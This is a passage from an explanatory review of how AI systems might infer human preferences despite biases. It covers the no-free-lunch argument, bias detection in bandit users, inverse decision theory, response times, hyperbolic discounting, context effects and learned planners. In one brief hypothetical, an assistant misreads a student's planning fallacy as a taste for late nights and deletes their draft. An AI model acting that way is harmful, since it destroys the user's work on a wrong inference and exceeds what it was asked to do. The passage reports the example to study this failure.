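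Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but they do not prove this. Their main reason is that a reasonable pair has to specify how far behaviour falls short in each situation. In an experiment on *anchoring*, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to capture how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and every action is a mistake under the anti-greedy pair.

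This part of the argument is weaker. Human behaviour might come from wants combined with imperfect planning, in which case a reasonable pair could be the shortest way to generate it. Occam's razor would then favour that pair, but perhaps only slightly, since the degenerate pairs and the negated one would be at most a few bits longer. The exact difference in length matters because one bit only doubles the odds, while 10 bits change them by a factor of about 1,000.

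The constant depends in turn on the programming language. The theorem would fail in a language designed so that the program for the right pair is the single character "0" and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as negation and finding a maximum have short programs. Researchers have no agreed definition of "reasonable", but an observer would already have to know which pair is right to design a language that favours it.

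Other versions of the razor have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Penalising only complex rewards favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and penalising only complex planners favours the greedy pair. In most sciences, further experiments can help when simplicity fails, because rival theories eventually make different predictions, but all the pairs that fit a policy predict the same behaviour in every situation the policy covers.

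### A biased user who looks unbiased

The ambiguity between bias and preference can remain even if the observer rules out the implausible planners that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. Biechy and colleagues show that it can persist when the observer knows exactly how a person learns and decides, apart from one possible bias.

In this model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with its own fixed probability of success, which neither the user nor the observer knows. The user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses by *Thompson sampling*, which means they draw a plausible success rate for each option at random from their current beliefs, then pick the option with the highest draw. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

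A biased user perceives some outcomes wrongly. They see a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with true success rate μ therefore seems to them to have the rate

ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ)

Biechy and colleagues prove that a biased user in a world with success rates μ behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a world with success rates ν. If both start with the same beliefs, then for any number of rounds T,

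P(a₁, …, a_T given biased, μ) = P(a₁, …, a_T given unbiased, ν)

where a₁ to a_T are the user's choices. The proof goes round by round. Two users with the same beliefs are equally likely to pick each option. They are then equally likely to perceive a success, and so to move to the same new beliefs.

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, for example, four options that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. The options stay in the same order here, but other values of u and v reverse it. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, an option that succeeds 80% of the time seems to succeed 40% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time seems to succeed 70% of the time. The user will come to favour the worse option, and an observer who assumes that their choices show what they want will recommend more of it.

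No statistical method can tell from choices alone which user is biased, so an observer who starts with even odds will stay at even odds however many choices they see. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, two standard classifiers and the theoretically optimal rule all identified the biased user about 50% of the time, as the theorem requires. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, did no better. The bias is hidden only because the observer doesn't know how good the options are, so an observer who also saw the outcomes could tell the users apart.

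### Exposing a bias by forcing failures

Biechy and colleagues also studied *confirmation bias*, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. In this version the user perceives every success correctly, but the probability that they recognise a failure is at most

C·(1 − m)^q

where m is the user's current estimate of the option's success rate, C is a positive constant and q is greater than 1. The more confident the user is, the more failures they explain away, which makes them more confident still. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user's initial beliefs about the other options don't put too much weight on near-certain success, there is a positive probability that the user will choose an inferior option for ever. The user's expected loss compared with always choosing the best option then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For an unbiased user it grows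 only logarithmically.

In one simulation, the best of four options succeeded 80% of the time, but in 1,824 of 4,000 runs the biased user became stuck on an option that succeeded 50% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had lost on average 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

An observer who can control outcomes can expose this bias by making the favoured option fail many times in a row. Suppose the user's belief about the option is equivalent to having seen A successes and B failures. After n forced failures, the two kinds of user have very different estimates of its success rate:

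- unbiased user: A / (A + B + n), which falls towards 0
- biased user who sees every failure as a success: (A + n) / (A + B + n), which rises towards 1

With A = 5 and B = 1, both users' estimates start at 83%. After 16 forced failures, the unbiased user's estimate is 23% and the biased user's is 95%. The observer then watches the next choice and concludes that a user who stays with the option is biased. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures makes the probability of error as small as required, provided the user was already confident enough in the option for the bias to take effect.

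In simulations, an observer who controlled both the choice and the outcome needed 16 rounds to identify 95% of users correctly. Another version, which forces a failure only when the user picks the option voluntarily, took 27 rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased users, an average of 9.6 compared with 16.1. The theorem guarantees this accuracy only after 260 rounds.

These simulated users were so biased that they perceived almost every failure as a success. Biechy and colleagues also tried a weaker bias, under which a user with an estimate of 83% would still misread about 89% of failures. With that bias, the test did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds. The test also assumes that users care only about success, but a football fan who keeps going to matches after 16 defeats may be aware of the results and go for other reasons.

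Forced failures don't always expose the fixed bias. If the user recognises every failure but misses some successes (v = 0), they respond to forced failures just as an unbiased user would. If v is above zero, the failures provide some evidence of the bias, but nobody has worked out how much. It also remains open whether an observer who never intervenes could detect confirmation bias, since the proof that a bias can be undetectable from choices covers only the fixed kind.

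Sixteen failures in a row would drive many real users away, and some of those who went through them would have had no bias to detect. Biechy and colleagues consider even sixteen far too disruptive for practical use and think fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that users consent to, with counter-evidence that users can verify. They also warn that a user who resists the evidence may be right, and that detecting a bias doesn't correct it. They have not tested the method on people.

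### Assumptions that can break the tie

If the observer knows the person's reward on some tasks, behaviour on those tasks is direct evidence about the planner. If the person acts differently when paid to pursue different goals, their planner is not indifferent, and if they usually achieve those goals, it is not anti-greedy. As with fitting β, tasks with known rewards tend to be artificial. A smoker playing a game for money may reveal how impulsive he is with money, but the observer can draw conclusions about cigarettes only by assuming that he plans the same way in both settings.

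Assuming that people use one planner across tasks is useful because it lets us combine evidence from those tasks. But this assumption doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs on its own, since a single planner that is indifferent to reward can produce a person's behaviour on every task. The assumption is also often false. Anchoring seems to differ between chocolate and wine, and a man who can't resist cigarettes may be careful with his savings.

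Another option is to assume that people are nearly rational. This excludes the anti-greedy planner and makes it unlikely that a person wants the opposite of what they usually choose. But it also favours the wrong conclusion about a smoker who wants to quit, because smoking twenty cigarettes a day looks much more like the behaviour of a nearly rational person who wants to smoke. The assumption therefore works worst where a bias is strong and persistent. Some algorithms combine this assumption with known rewards to learn a planner from data.

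### Decisions under uncertainty

Decisions can reveal more about people's preferences when the facts are uncertain. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a possible heart attack. If the diagnosis were always certain, every doctor would treat the patients who were having one and send the others home, regardless of how much worse they thought it was to miss a heart attack than to treat someone unnecessarily. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the decision depends partly on how the doctor weighs those two mistakes.

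Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient, and scale the losses so that failing to treat a heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c·(1 − q) from treating the patient and (1 − c)·q from not treating. Treating is at least as good whenever q ≥ c. An observer can therefore infer c from the lowest risk at which the doctor treats. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of 20% or more, and nobody below that, considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

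Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

ln(2/δ) / (d·ε)

decisions, where d measures how common cases near the threshold are. If every level of risk is equally common, d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If every case is certain, d is 0 and no amount of data will do. Laidlaw and Russell call this approach *inverse decision theory*, after earlier work that introduced it.

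The method also works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them optimally. An observer who knows this can calculate the risk from those two measurements and find the threshold as before, and the sample-size formula has the same form. An observer who doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses can still find c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows roughly with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

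An observer who assumes only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal still can't separate bias from preference. Suppose again that every level of risk is equally common and that the doctor treats patients whose risk is 60% or more. This is the best rule if c is 0.6. But if c is 0.5, the rule's average loss is only 4% higher than that of the best rule, so an observer who allows for errors of that size can't tell which value is right. Observing more decisions would locate the doctor's threshold more precisely but wouldn't determine c.

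The method also assumes that the observer knows the true risks and that the doctor judges risk correctly from the measurements they use. A doctor who starts to treat at a true risk of 10% might judge risk accurately and have a c of 0.1, or might believe that every risk in this range is twice its true value and have a c of 0.2. As with Biechy and colleagues' users, a distorted perception and a different preference lead to the same decisions.

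### How long people take to choose

Observers can also look for evidence of how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and must decide whether to stay in against Bob. She might want to win his money and stay in because her cards lead her to expect a win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing and stay in because his confidence leads her to expect a loss. She stays in either way, but an observer who could read her reasoning would learn what she wants. Nobody can yet read a person's thoughts like this, and an observer who could would still have to interpret them correctly.

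Response time is a much cruder sign of the process, but it is easy to record. Psychologists often explain it with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for two options accumulates with random noise until it reaches a threshold. Let v be the average speed at which evidence builds up in favour of A, which the model equates with the utility gap, and let b be the amount of evidence the person needs before deciding. The probability of choosing A is then

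P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2·b·v))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) shows for the case b = 1. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) interprets the threshold b as caution, because people with a higher threshold decide more slowly but more consistently. As with β and the utility gap, choices reveal only the product of b and v. The average decision time is (b/v) × (P(A) − P(B)), which also depends on their ratio, so choices and decision times together separate the two. If one person has twice the threshold and half the utility gap of another, both choose A equally often, but the more cautious person takes four times as long on average.

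*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to correct an error that arises when RLHF pools comparisons from people who disagree. Suppose a quarter of raters prefer A by 5 and the rest prefer B by 1, with β = 1. The average utility gap is 0.5 in favour of A. But raters choose A only 45% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices estimates a gap of 0.2 in favour of B. The estimate misses the strength of the minority's preference because each choice counts once, however strong the preference behind it.

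Echenique and colleagues convert each choice and its response time into an estimate of that rater's utility gap. Each estimate is very noisy, but its expected value is correct, so the average over many raters approaches the true average. They prove that this works even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. The threshold b has to be the same for everyone, but they can estimate it from the distribution of response times.

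A test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between the estimated preferences and the target was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the Bradley–Terry model. The improvement is small, and the target was the average of Bradley–Terry estimates made separately for each person. The experiment therefore shows that response times help recover an average across people, but it doesn't test whether they reveal what those people really wanted.

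Applying the method to language models would require new data, since the standard datasets of comparisons don't include response times. Response times are easy to record, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that researchers can often recover them from time stamps in experiments designed for other purposes. They are harder to interpret, because a rater comparing two long answers spends much of the time reading, and may also respond slowly because of tiredness or an interruption. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response time as a signal of preference strength but acknowledges that the relationship is complex.

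Response times also cannot separate bias from preference. They can separate the strength of whatever drives a choice from how cautiously a person decides, but what drives the choice may itself be a bias. For example, if a smoker reaches for a cigarette without hesitation, the drift-diffusion model would infer a strong preference for smoking.

### Which departures count as bias

All of these methods assume something about what people want or how they fall short of it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because no observation of behaviour can establish them. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be.

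Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with three cases in which one detail changes how much people will pay for chocolates. In the first, people offer more if their social security numbers end in higher digits, an anchoring effect that almost everyone would call a bias. In the second, they offer less because the seller is rude. In the third, they offer less because the chocolates taste disgusting, which almost everyone would call a preference.

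In all three cases, the price changes when a detail changes. An analyst could fit any of them equally well with a term for bias or a difference in utility. The rude seller is the hard case because rudeness doesn't affect the taste of the chocolates, but people may reasonably care about how a seller treats them. If a shopping assistant treats their reaction as a bias, it will send them to the rude seller whenever his chocolates are slightly cheaper.

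People agree about many such cases, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, which an AI system might learn from them. But the agreement has limits. They cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. So if a system asks people which of their choices were mistakes, their answers will depend partly on how and when it asks.

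People may sometimes have no settled preference to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who rate the outputs of language models often form an opinion on the spot, especially about questions of value. Removing the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If a rater had no view before the question, a choice model can still assign utilities to the answers, but those utilities will partly reflect how the question was asked.

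## Choice models that build in specific biases

An analyst who specifies in advance how people go wrong can add that bias to the choice model as a term in the formula, like the bonus for the London trip. A free parameter sets the strength of the bias, and the analyst estimates it together with the utilities.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but some of the same people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A constant daily discount factor γ can't explain both choices, because it makes the extra day's wait worthwhile whenever 110·γ is more than 100, whether that day is tomorrow or a month away. An observer who assumes a constant factor has to treat one of the two choices as a random mistake.

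*Hyperbolic discounting* replaces the constant factor with a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens:

value = r / (1 + k·d)

Here r is the reward, d is the delay, and k sets the strength of the bias. With k at 0.2 per day, the values are:

| When the $100 arrives | Value of $100 | Value of $110 one day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 30 days | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
| In 5 days | 50 | 50 | Either |
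| Today | 100 | 91.7 | $100 |

A single parameter, k, explains the reversal without any change in what the person wants. The two original choices barely narrow down its value, because any k above 0.1 produces them. The timing of the switch is more informative. Someone who switches when the $100 is five days away has a k of 0.2, and someone who switches at eight days has a k of 0.5, assuming they value $110 exactly 10% more than $100.

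Treating k as a bias is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. It gives priority to what a person wanted when planning a month ahead over what the same person wants when the money is within reach.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues built hyperbolic discounting into a planner. An action's value is its immediate utility divided by 1 + k·d, where d is the delay and k is the discount rate, plus the expected value of what follows, calculated with the delay one step longer. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann rule. Calculating what follows requires the person to predict their own later choices, which people can do in two ways. A *naive* planner expects to weigh the options later just as they do now. A *sophisticated* planner knows that they will be tempted by whatever is close at the time.

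The test case was a walk through a small grid of streets with places to eat. Suppose k is 1 per step, a vegetarian café is worth 10 and doughnuts are worth 4. The café is seven steps away, and the direct route passes a doughnut shop after five. Another shop in the same chain is four steps from the start, in a different direction.

At the start, the café has a discounted value of 10/8, or 1.25, and the nearer doughnut shop 4/5, or 0.8, so both kinds of planner prefer the café. But at the door of the shop on the direct route, the doughnuts are worth 4 and the café, two steps further on, only 3.3. The naive planner sets off for the café by this route but stops at the shop and eats doughnuts. The sophisticated planner predicts this and takes a nine-step route that avoids the shop, since the café's value by that route is 10/10, or 1, which is still more than the doughnuts' 0.8.

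A rational person would not take the naive planner's walk. Anyone who wanted doughnuts would have gone to the nearer branch, and anyone who wanted the café would have kept walking. An observer who allows for naive planning can explain the walk and can also infer that, with these distances and this k, doughnuts must be worth between 3.3 and 6.25 to the person. If they were worth less, the person would have resisted them, and if they were worth more, the person would have gone straight to the nearer branch.

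Evans and colleagues also let the person be wrong about the world. The person has beliefs about which places are open and updates them by Bayes' rule on seeing a closed door. The observer then infers everything together:

P(utilities, beliefs, k, type, β given actions) ∝ P(actions given all five) × P(all five)

"Type" records whether the person discounts hyperbolically at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. The algorithm evaluates this product over a grid of possible values, and often finds several explanations for the same choice. If someone took the long route and the noodle shop on it was closed, they may have been avoiding doughnuts, or they may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. Someone who walked to the further doughnut shop may have given in to temptation, not known that the nearer one was open, or liked the further one better.

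In one example, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, when they took a longer route. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the person prefers doughnuts and attributes the café visit to noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour closely fits how a sophisticated planner would avoid temptation. That probability rose when Evans and colleagues made very noisy behaviour less likely in the prior.

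They then showed the same walks to people. When 120 subjects knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had chosen the café before, they gave their highest ratings to explanations about yielding to temptation or avoiding it. Other subjects, who didn't have that background, wrote their own explanations and gave false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

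Fifty subjects saw the three meals, and 54% of them concluded that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but the comparison is weak evidence that the model matches human judgment. A split of 27 to 23 could easily arise if people were guessing. The 54% is also a share of people, while the 59% is a degree of belief.

### People as a standard of comparison

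In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) ran a larger test of how people interpret each other's choices. They gave 85 students a set of 47 cards, each showing someone's choice between bags of candy. The students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one candy, X. Taking a bag with only X over a bag with four other candies is strong evidence, while taking a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with a single candy is weak evidence, because almost anyone would do it.

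Jern and colleagues added up the utilities of the candies in each bag, applied the Bradley–Terry rule and inverted it with Bayes' rule. The rank correlation between the model's order and the students' average order was 0.98 for the half of the students whose bags contained candy and 0.90 for the half whose bags contained electric shocks. The inversion was essential, because a version that used only the probability of each choice for someone who liked X best had a correlation of −0.51 for candy. Everyone takes the bag when only one is on offer, and this version wrongly counted the certainty of that choice as evidence of a preference for X.

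In another experiment, 30 people treated a repeated choice as stronger evidence of a preference than a single one. If they had assumed that others always choose the best option, repetition would have added no evidence. So people seem to allow for noise when they interpret choices, much as the Boltzmann rule does.

These results show that inverting a choice model comes close to how people ordinarily interpret one another. This is useful if, as Armstrong and Mindermann suggest, an AI system has to learn its normative assumptions from people. The results don't show that the interpretations are correct, because the researchers invented the choices in both studies and there was no true preference to check against. Some of the subjects who inferred that the doughnut eater likes vegetarian food may have done so because they themselves think it is the better choice. Evans and colleagues said that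 finding a standard other than human judgement was a priority.

Agreement is also weak evidence about which choice model is right. When Jern and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry rule with the probit model, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.90. They also point out a case their model gets wrong. If a commuter drives to work when the alternative is a red bus, an observer who starts with even odds on a utility gap of +1 or −1 assigns a 73% probability to the commuter preferring driving. Adding a blue bus that is otherwise identical raises this to 79%, although turning down a second copy of the same bus reveals nothing new.

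### Choice models for context effects

Models of context effects drop the assumption that the odds between two options are the same on every menu. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, suppose that people who compare two items look only at the features on which the items differ most. Let x(i, f) be item i's score on feature f, and w(f) the weight that the person gives to that feature. The gap that enters the Bradley–Terry formula is

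gap = Σ w(f) × [x(i, f) − x(j, f)]

and the sum runs over only the t features with the largest differences between i and j. The person's true utility, by assumption, is the weighted sum over all the features.

Consider three flats that a tenant scores on three features, each with a weight of 0.5:

| Flat | Price | Space | Location | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 5.0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
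| C | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4.0 |

If the tenant considers only the most different feature (t = 1), they pick A over B for its price and B over C for its space, each 95% of the time, but they also pick C over A for its location 92% of the time, even though A is the best flat and C the worst. A Bradley–Terry model gives each flat a single utility, so it can't reproduce this cycle. When fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons, it estimates almost equal utilities, with gaps of about 0.04 where the true gaps are 0.5.

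More data doesn't fix such an error. In Bower and Balzano's simulations with 100 items and ten features, more comparisons kept reducing the error in the correct model's estimated weights but left the ordinary model's error unchanged.

Bower and Balzano also tested the salient-feature model on judgements of how compact the shapes of US legislative districts are. People had compared some districts in pairs and ranked others in longer lists. Twenty pairs had data of both kinds, and for four of them people usually chose one district in the direct comparison but ranked the other higher in the lists. The researchers fitted the weights to 5,150 paired choices and used them to predict the longer rankings. The salient-feature model did better than the ordinary one on six of seven sets of rankings. In one set, its average correlation with people's rankings was 0.42, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary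 model.

This is a better test than predicting more paired choices because it checks whether correcting for the bias recovers a judgement made under other conditions. It still depends on people considering every feature when they rank a list. The two models did about equally well on comparisons of shoes, where there were no rankings to predict. The district data contained no full circles like the one with the flats, although milder inconsistencies were common.

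Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, let every feature count, but with weights that depend on the menu. In their *linear context logit*, the utility of item i on menu C is

u(i on C) = (θ + A·x_C) · x_i

where x_i lists the item's features and x_C is their average over the menu. The vector θ holds the base weights. The matrix A says how much the average of each feature raises or lowers the weight on every other feature, and on itself. If A is zero, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

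Their example is a diner who chooses a restaurant by price, speed of service and wine, with base weights of −1, 1 and 1. Each time the average price score of the restaurants on offer rises by 1, the weight on speed falls by 1 and the weight on wine rises by 1. Steak Deluxe scores (1, 0, 1) and Château Caviar scores (1, −3, 2). With the base weights, the diner prefers Steak Deluxe by 2. When only these two restaurants are on offer, the average price score is 1 and the weights become −1, 0 and 2, so the diner prefers Château Caviar by 2. Adding Burger Express, which scores (−1, 2, −1), lowers the average to 1/3, and the diner again prefers Steak Deluxe to Château Caviar, by 0.67.

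An analyst can estimate θ and A only if the menus vary enough. With three features there are 12 parameters, and the data must include at least four menus whose average features don't all lie in one plane. Tomlinson and Benson prove that enough variety among the menus and their items determines θ and A uniquely, and standard optimisation methods will find them.

However, a unique θ does not determine a unique preference, because the base weights describe choices from a menu whose average features are all zero, and the analyst decides where zero is. If zero on the price scale meant an expensive menu, the same choices would give base weights that favour wine. As with the decoy, the analyst has to decide which menu reveals what people want. Perhaps no single menu does, since a diner may sensibly care more about wine when paying for an expensive dinner.

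Tomlinson and Benson fitted the model to records of real choices. It significantly improved the fit for three datasets, reducing the negative log-likelihood by 9% for one set of choices between cars, 0.5% for sushi and 0.2% for 276,593 hotel bookings. It did not significantly improve the fit for two smaller sets of car choices. People who saw more oily sushi were more averse to oiliness, and people whose search results had higher star ratings picked more expensive hotels. Tomlinson and Benson treat these as correlations. A traveller who wants luxury may search in a way that brings up better hotels, in which case the search results reflect the preference instead of changing it.

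### How far ahead a person can think

Some mistakes happen because the best action is hard to find, but the Boltzmann rule predicts the same chance of missing it however hard it is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of someone who heads for their favourite exit in a maze where the route is easy to find, but for a less attractive exit in a maze where it is hard to find. If the route to the favourite exit is equally long in both mazes, the Boltzmann rule predicts the same behaviour in both, so an observer who relies on it may conclude that the person's taste in exits has changed.

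Jacob and colleagues describe the person as running a planning procedure that stops after b steps, where b is the person's *budget*. The observer doesn't know b, so the probability of an action is an average over the possible budgets:

P(a in s) = Σ P(b) × P(a in s given reward and b)

Fitting this formula estimates both the reward and the distribution of budgets. The calculation takes little compute for any procedure that improves its answer step by step, because a run of 20 steps also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets.

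In a simulated maze with five exits, people differed only in their budget, the number of steps they looked ahead, which was 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. The budget model predicted 44% of their moves correctly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards. The model therefore had not fully inferred what the people wanted, even with the right kind and strength of bias.

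Their tests on human behaviour reveal more about budgets than about preferences. In chess, the researchers assumed that everyone wants to win. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move, which suggests that the budgets measure something real. But the budget model predicted moves only slightly better than the best earlier method, with 44.2% correct against 43.8%. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, it was about as accurate as the Boltzmann model.

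An assistant can also use a budget to decide what kind of help to give. If someone settles for the nearer exit because they can't find the way to the better one, a hint at the first turn toward the better exit helps them more than directions to the exit they usually reach.

### Biases missing from the list

Each of these models helps with the bias it describes. Researchers have described many other biases, including the planning errors catalogued by Chan and colleagues, but nobody has a complete list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of missing one with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. The student works late into the night and still misses the deadline.

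Most people would recognise the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. The student wanted to finish on time and misjudged the work. An observer that models only one bias, hyperbolic discounting, will look for an immediate reward that tempted the student, and may decide it was the late nights. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that acts on this conclusion and deletes the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

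Suppose a late rush and a missed deadline have a probability of 0.6 if the student underestimates the work (the planning fallacy), 0.3 if the student discounts hyperbolically and enjoys late nights, and 0.05 if the student acts at random. An observer who starts with equal belief in all three assigns the planning fallacy a probability of 63% after one missed deadline and 89% after three. If the observer leaves out the planning fallacy, its prior probability is zero, and no evidence can raise it. The observer then assigns hyperbolic discounting with a taste for late nights a probability of 86% after one missed deadline and more than 99% after three.

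Skalse and Abate showed that even a slightly wrong discount factor can ruin an inferred reward. An observer who estimates the strength of a bias from the data has a chance to correct this kind of error. But a free parameter can only adjust a bias that is already in the model. With enough free parameters, the observer may fit the student's behaviour closely and still have the wrong explanation, a risk that Steinhardt and Evans also point out.

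A longer list of biases is less likely to leave out the true one, but it also gives the observer more ways to explain each choice. Adding the planning fallacy would help with this student, but it could also lead the observer to misread another student who plans accurately, likes working at night and doesn't much mind missing the deadline.

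## Learning the choice model from data

An analyst can train a neural network to predict a person's choices from their utilities, without listing the person's biases in advance. The analyst then holds the network fixed and searches for the utilities that make it reproduce other choices, where the person's wants are unknown. For example, the impulsive person from the earlier examples picks the option they want less 73% of the time when the utility gap is 1. The network can learn this pattern from enough tasks with known utilities. If the person later picks C over D 73% of the time, the network reproduces that figure only when D is worth 1 more than C, so the analyst infers that the person prefers D.

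### A network that learns how someone plans

Shah and colleagues tried this on courses of action. Their planner is a *value iteration network*. Its layers repeat an approximate Bellman update, using data to learn details such as where each action leads. The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and outputs the probability of each action on each square. It is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would change those probabilities. Many small changes can then bring the output close to a person's behaviour. Changing the weights while the rewards stay fixed teaches the network how the person plans, and changing only the rewards gives an estimate of what the person wants.

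Behaviour alone can't determine both a person's rewards and how they plan, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way on every map. One also needs the person's true rewards on some maps. It fits a planning model to 7,000 of these maps and then infers the rewards on 1,000 others. The other algorithm needs no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It fits the planning model to 7,000 simulated plans from an optimal agent and uses it to make a first estimate of the person's rewards on 8,000 maps. It then adjusts the model and the rewards together, so the model can depart from optimal planning where that fits the person's behaviour better.

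The maps were 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Twelve simulated demonstrators moved through them. Six made no random errors: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would lead. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise added. To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for it and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan collected. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner, without adjusting it to the demonstrator.

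| Choice model | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

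On average, learning the planner beat assuming that the demonstrator was either optimal or Boltzmann-noisy. Much of the gain came from not having to know whether the demonstrator was noisy. Assuming optimality recovered only 8.5% of the reward when the demonstrator was unbiased but had Boltzmann noise. Learning also helped with some real biases. For the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, the algorithm with known rewards recovered more than 98% of the reward, compared with 77% or less under the Boltzmann assumption.

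Without noise, however, learning did hardly better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suspect that the biases mattered little in this task. If a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, even by a strange route, an observer who assumes optimality can identify that square, which is enough to score well.

The last row of the table shows how much performance is lost by using a network that only approximates planning. With an exact planner, the reward recovered from optimal demonstrators was 98.1%, compared with about 87% for a learned one. The exact planner also did better than either learning algorithm on all five noiseless biased demonstrators, even though it did not account for their biases. But it recovered only 8.7% from the unbiased demonstrator with Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that, until learned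 planners improve, systems will need a compromise between learning everything from data and building in known human biases.

### Good prediction is not good inference

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and checked how often each inferred planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's next action. They included a version that adjusted the planner and the rewards together from the beginning, without first training the planner on optimal behaviour. These are the results for optimal demonstrators:

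| Method | Actions predicted | Reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Learned jointly, from an optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned jointly, without that start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

Joint training without the optimal start predicted actions best for all twelve demonstrators, but it recovered only 2.6% of the reward for each of them. This suggests that the rewards it inferred had nothing to do with what the demonstrators wanted. The method that predicted actions worst recovered nearly all of the reward.

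This can happen because training only checks how well the network and the inferred rewards predict behaviour together. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pairs, a network that predicts movement towards the lowest rewards will be perfectly accurate if the inferred rewards are the true ones with their signs reversed. But a robot that maximises those inferred rewards will head for the worst squares on the map. Far more complicated encodings of the rewards are also possible. Training the network on optimal behaviour before using any real demonstrations encourages it to treat higher rewards as better.

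The exact planner's accuracy was barely above the 20% expected from guessing among the five actions. Shah and colleagues point out that several actions are often equally good in a given square, which makes high accuracy difficult for any method. Someone heading for the opposite corner may go up and then right, or right and then up, and an observer who predicts the wrong order can still be right about the destination.

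Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so a comparison using real people would lack the column for recovered reward. An analyst who compared these four methods by how well they predicted behaviour would choose the one whose inferred rewards were useless. Real people also supply far less data than the simulated demonstrators, who each provided 8,000 complete policies specifying what they would do on every square of every map.

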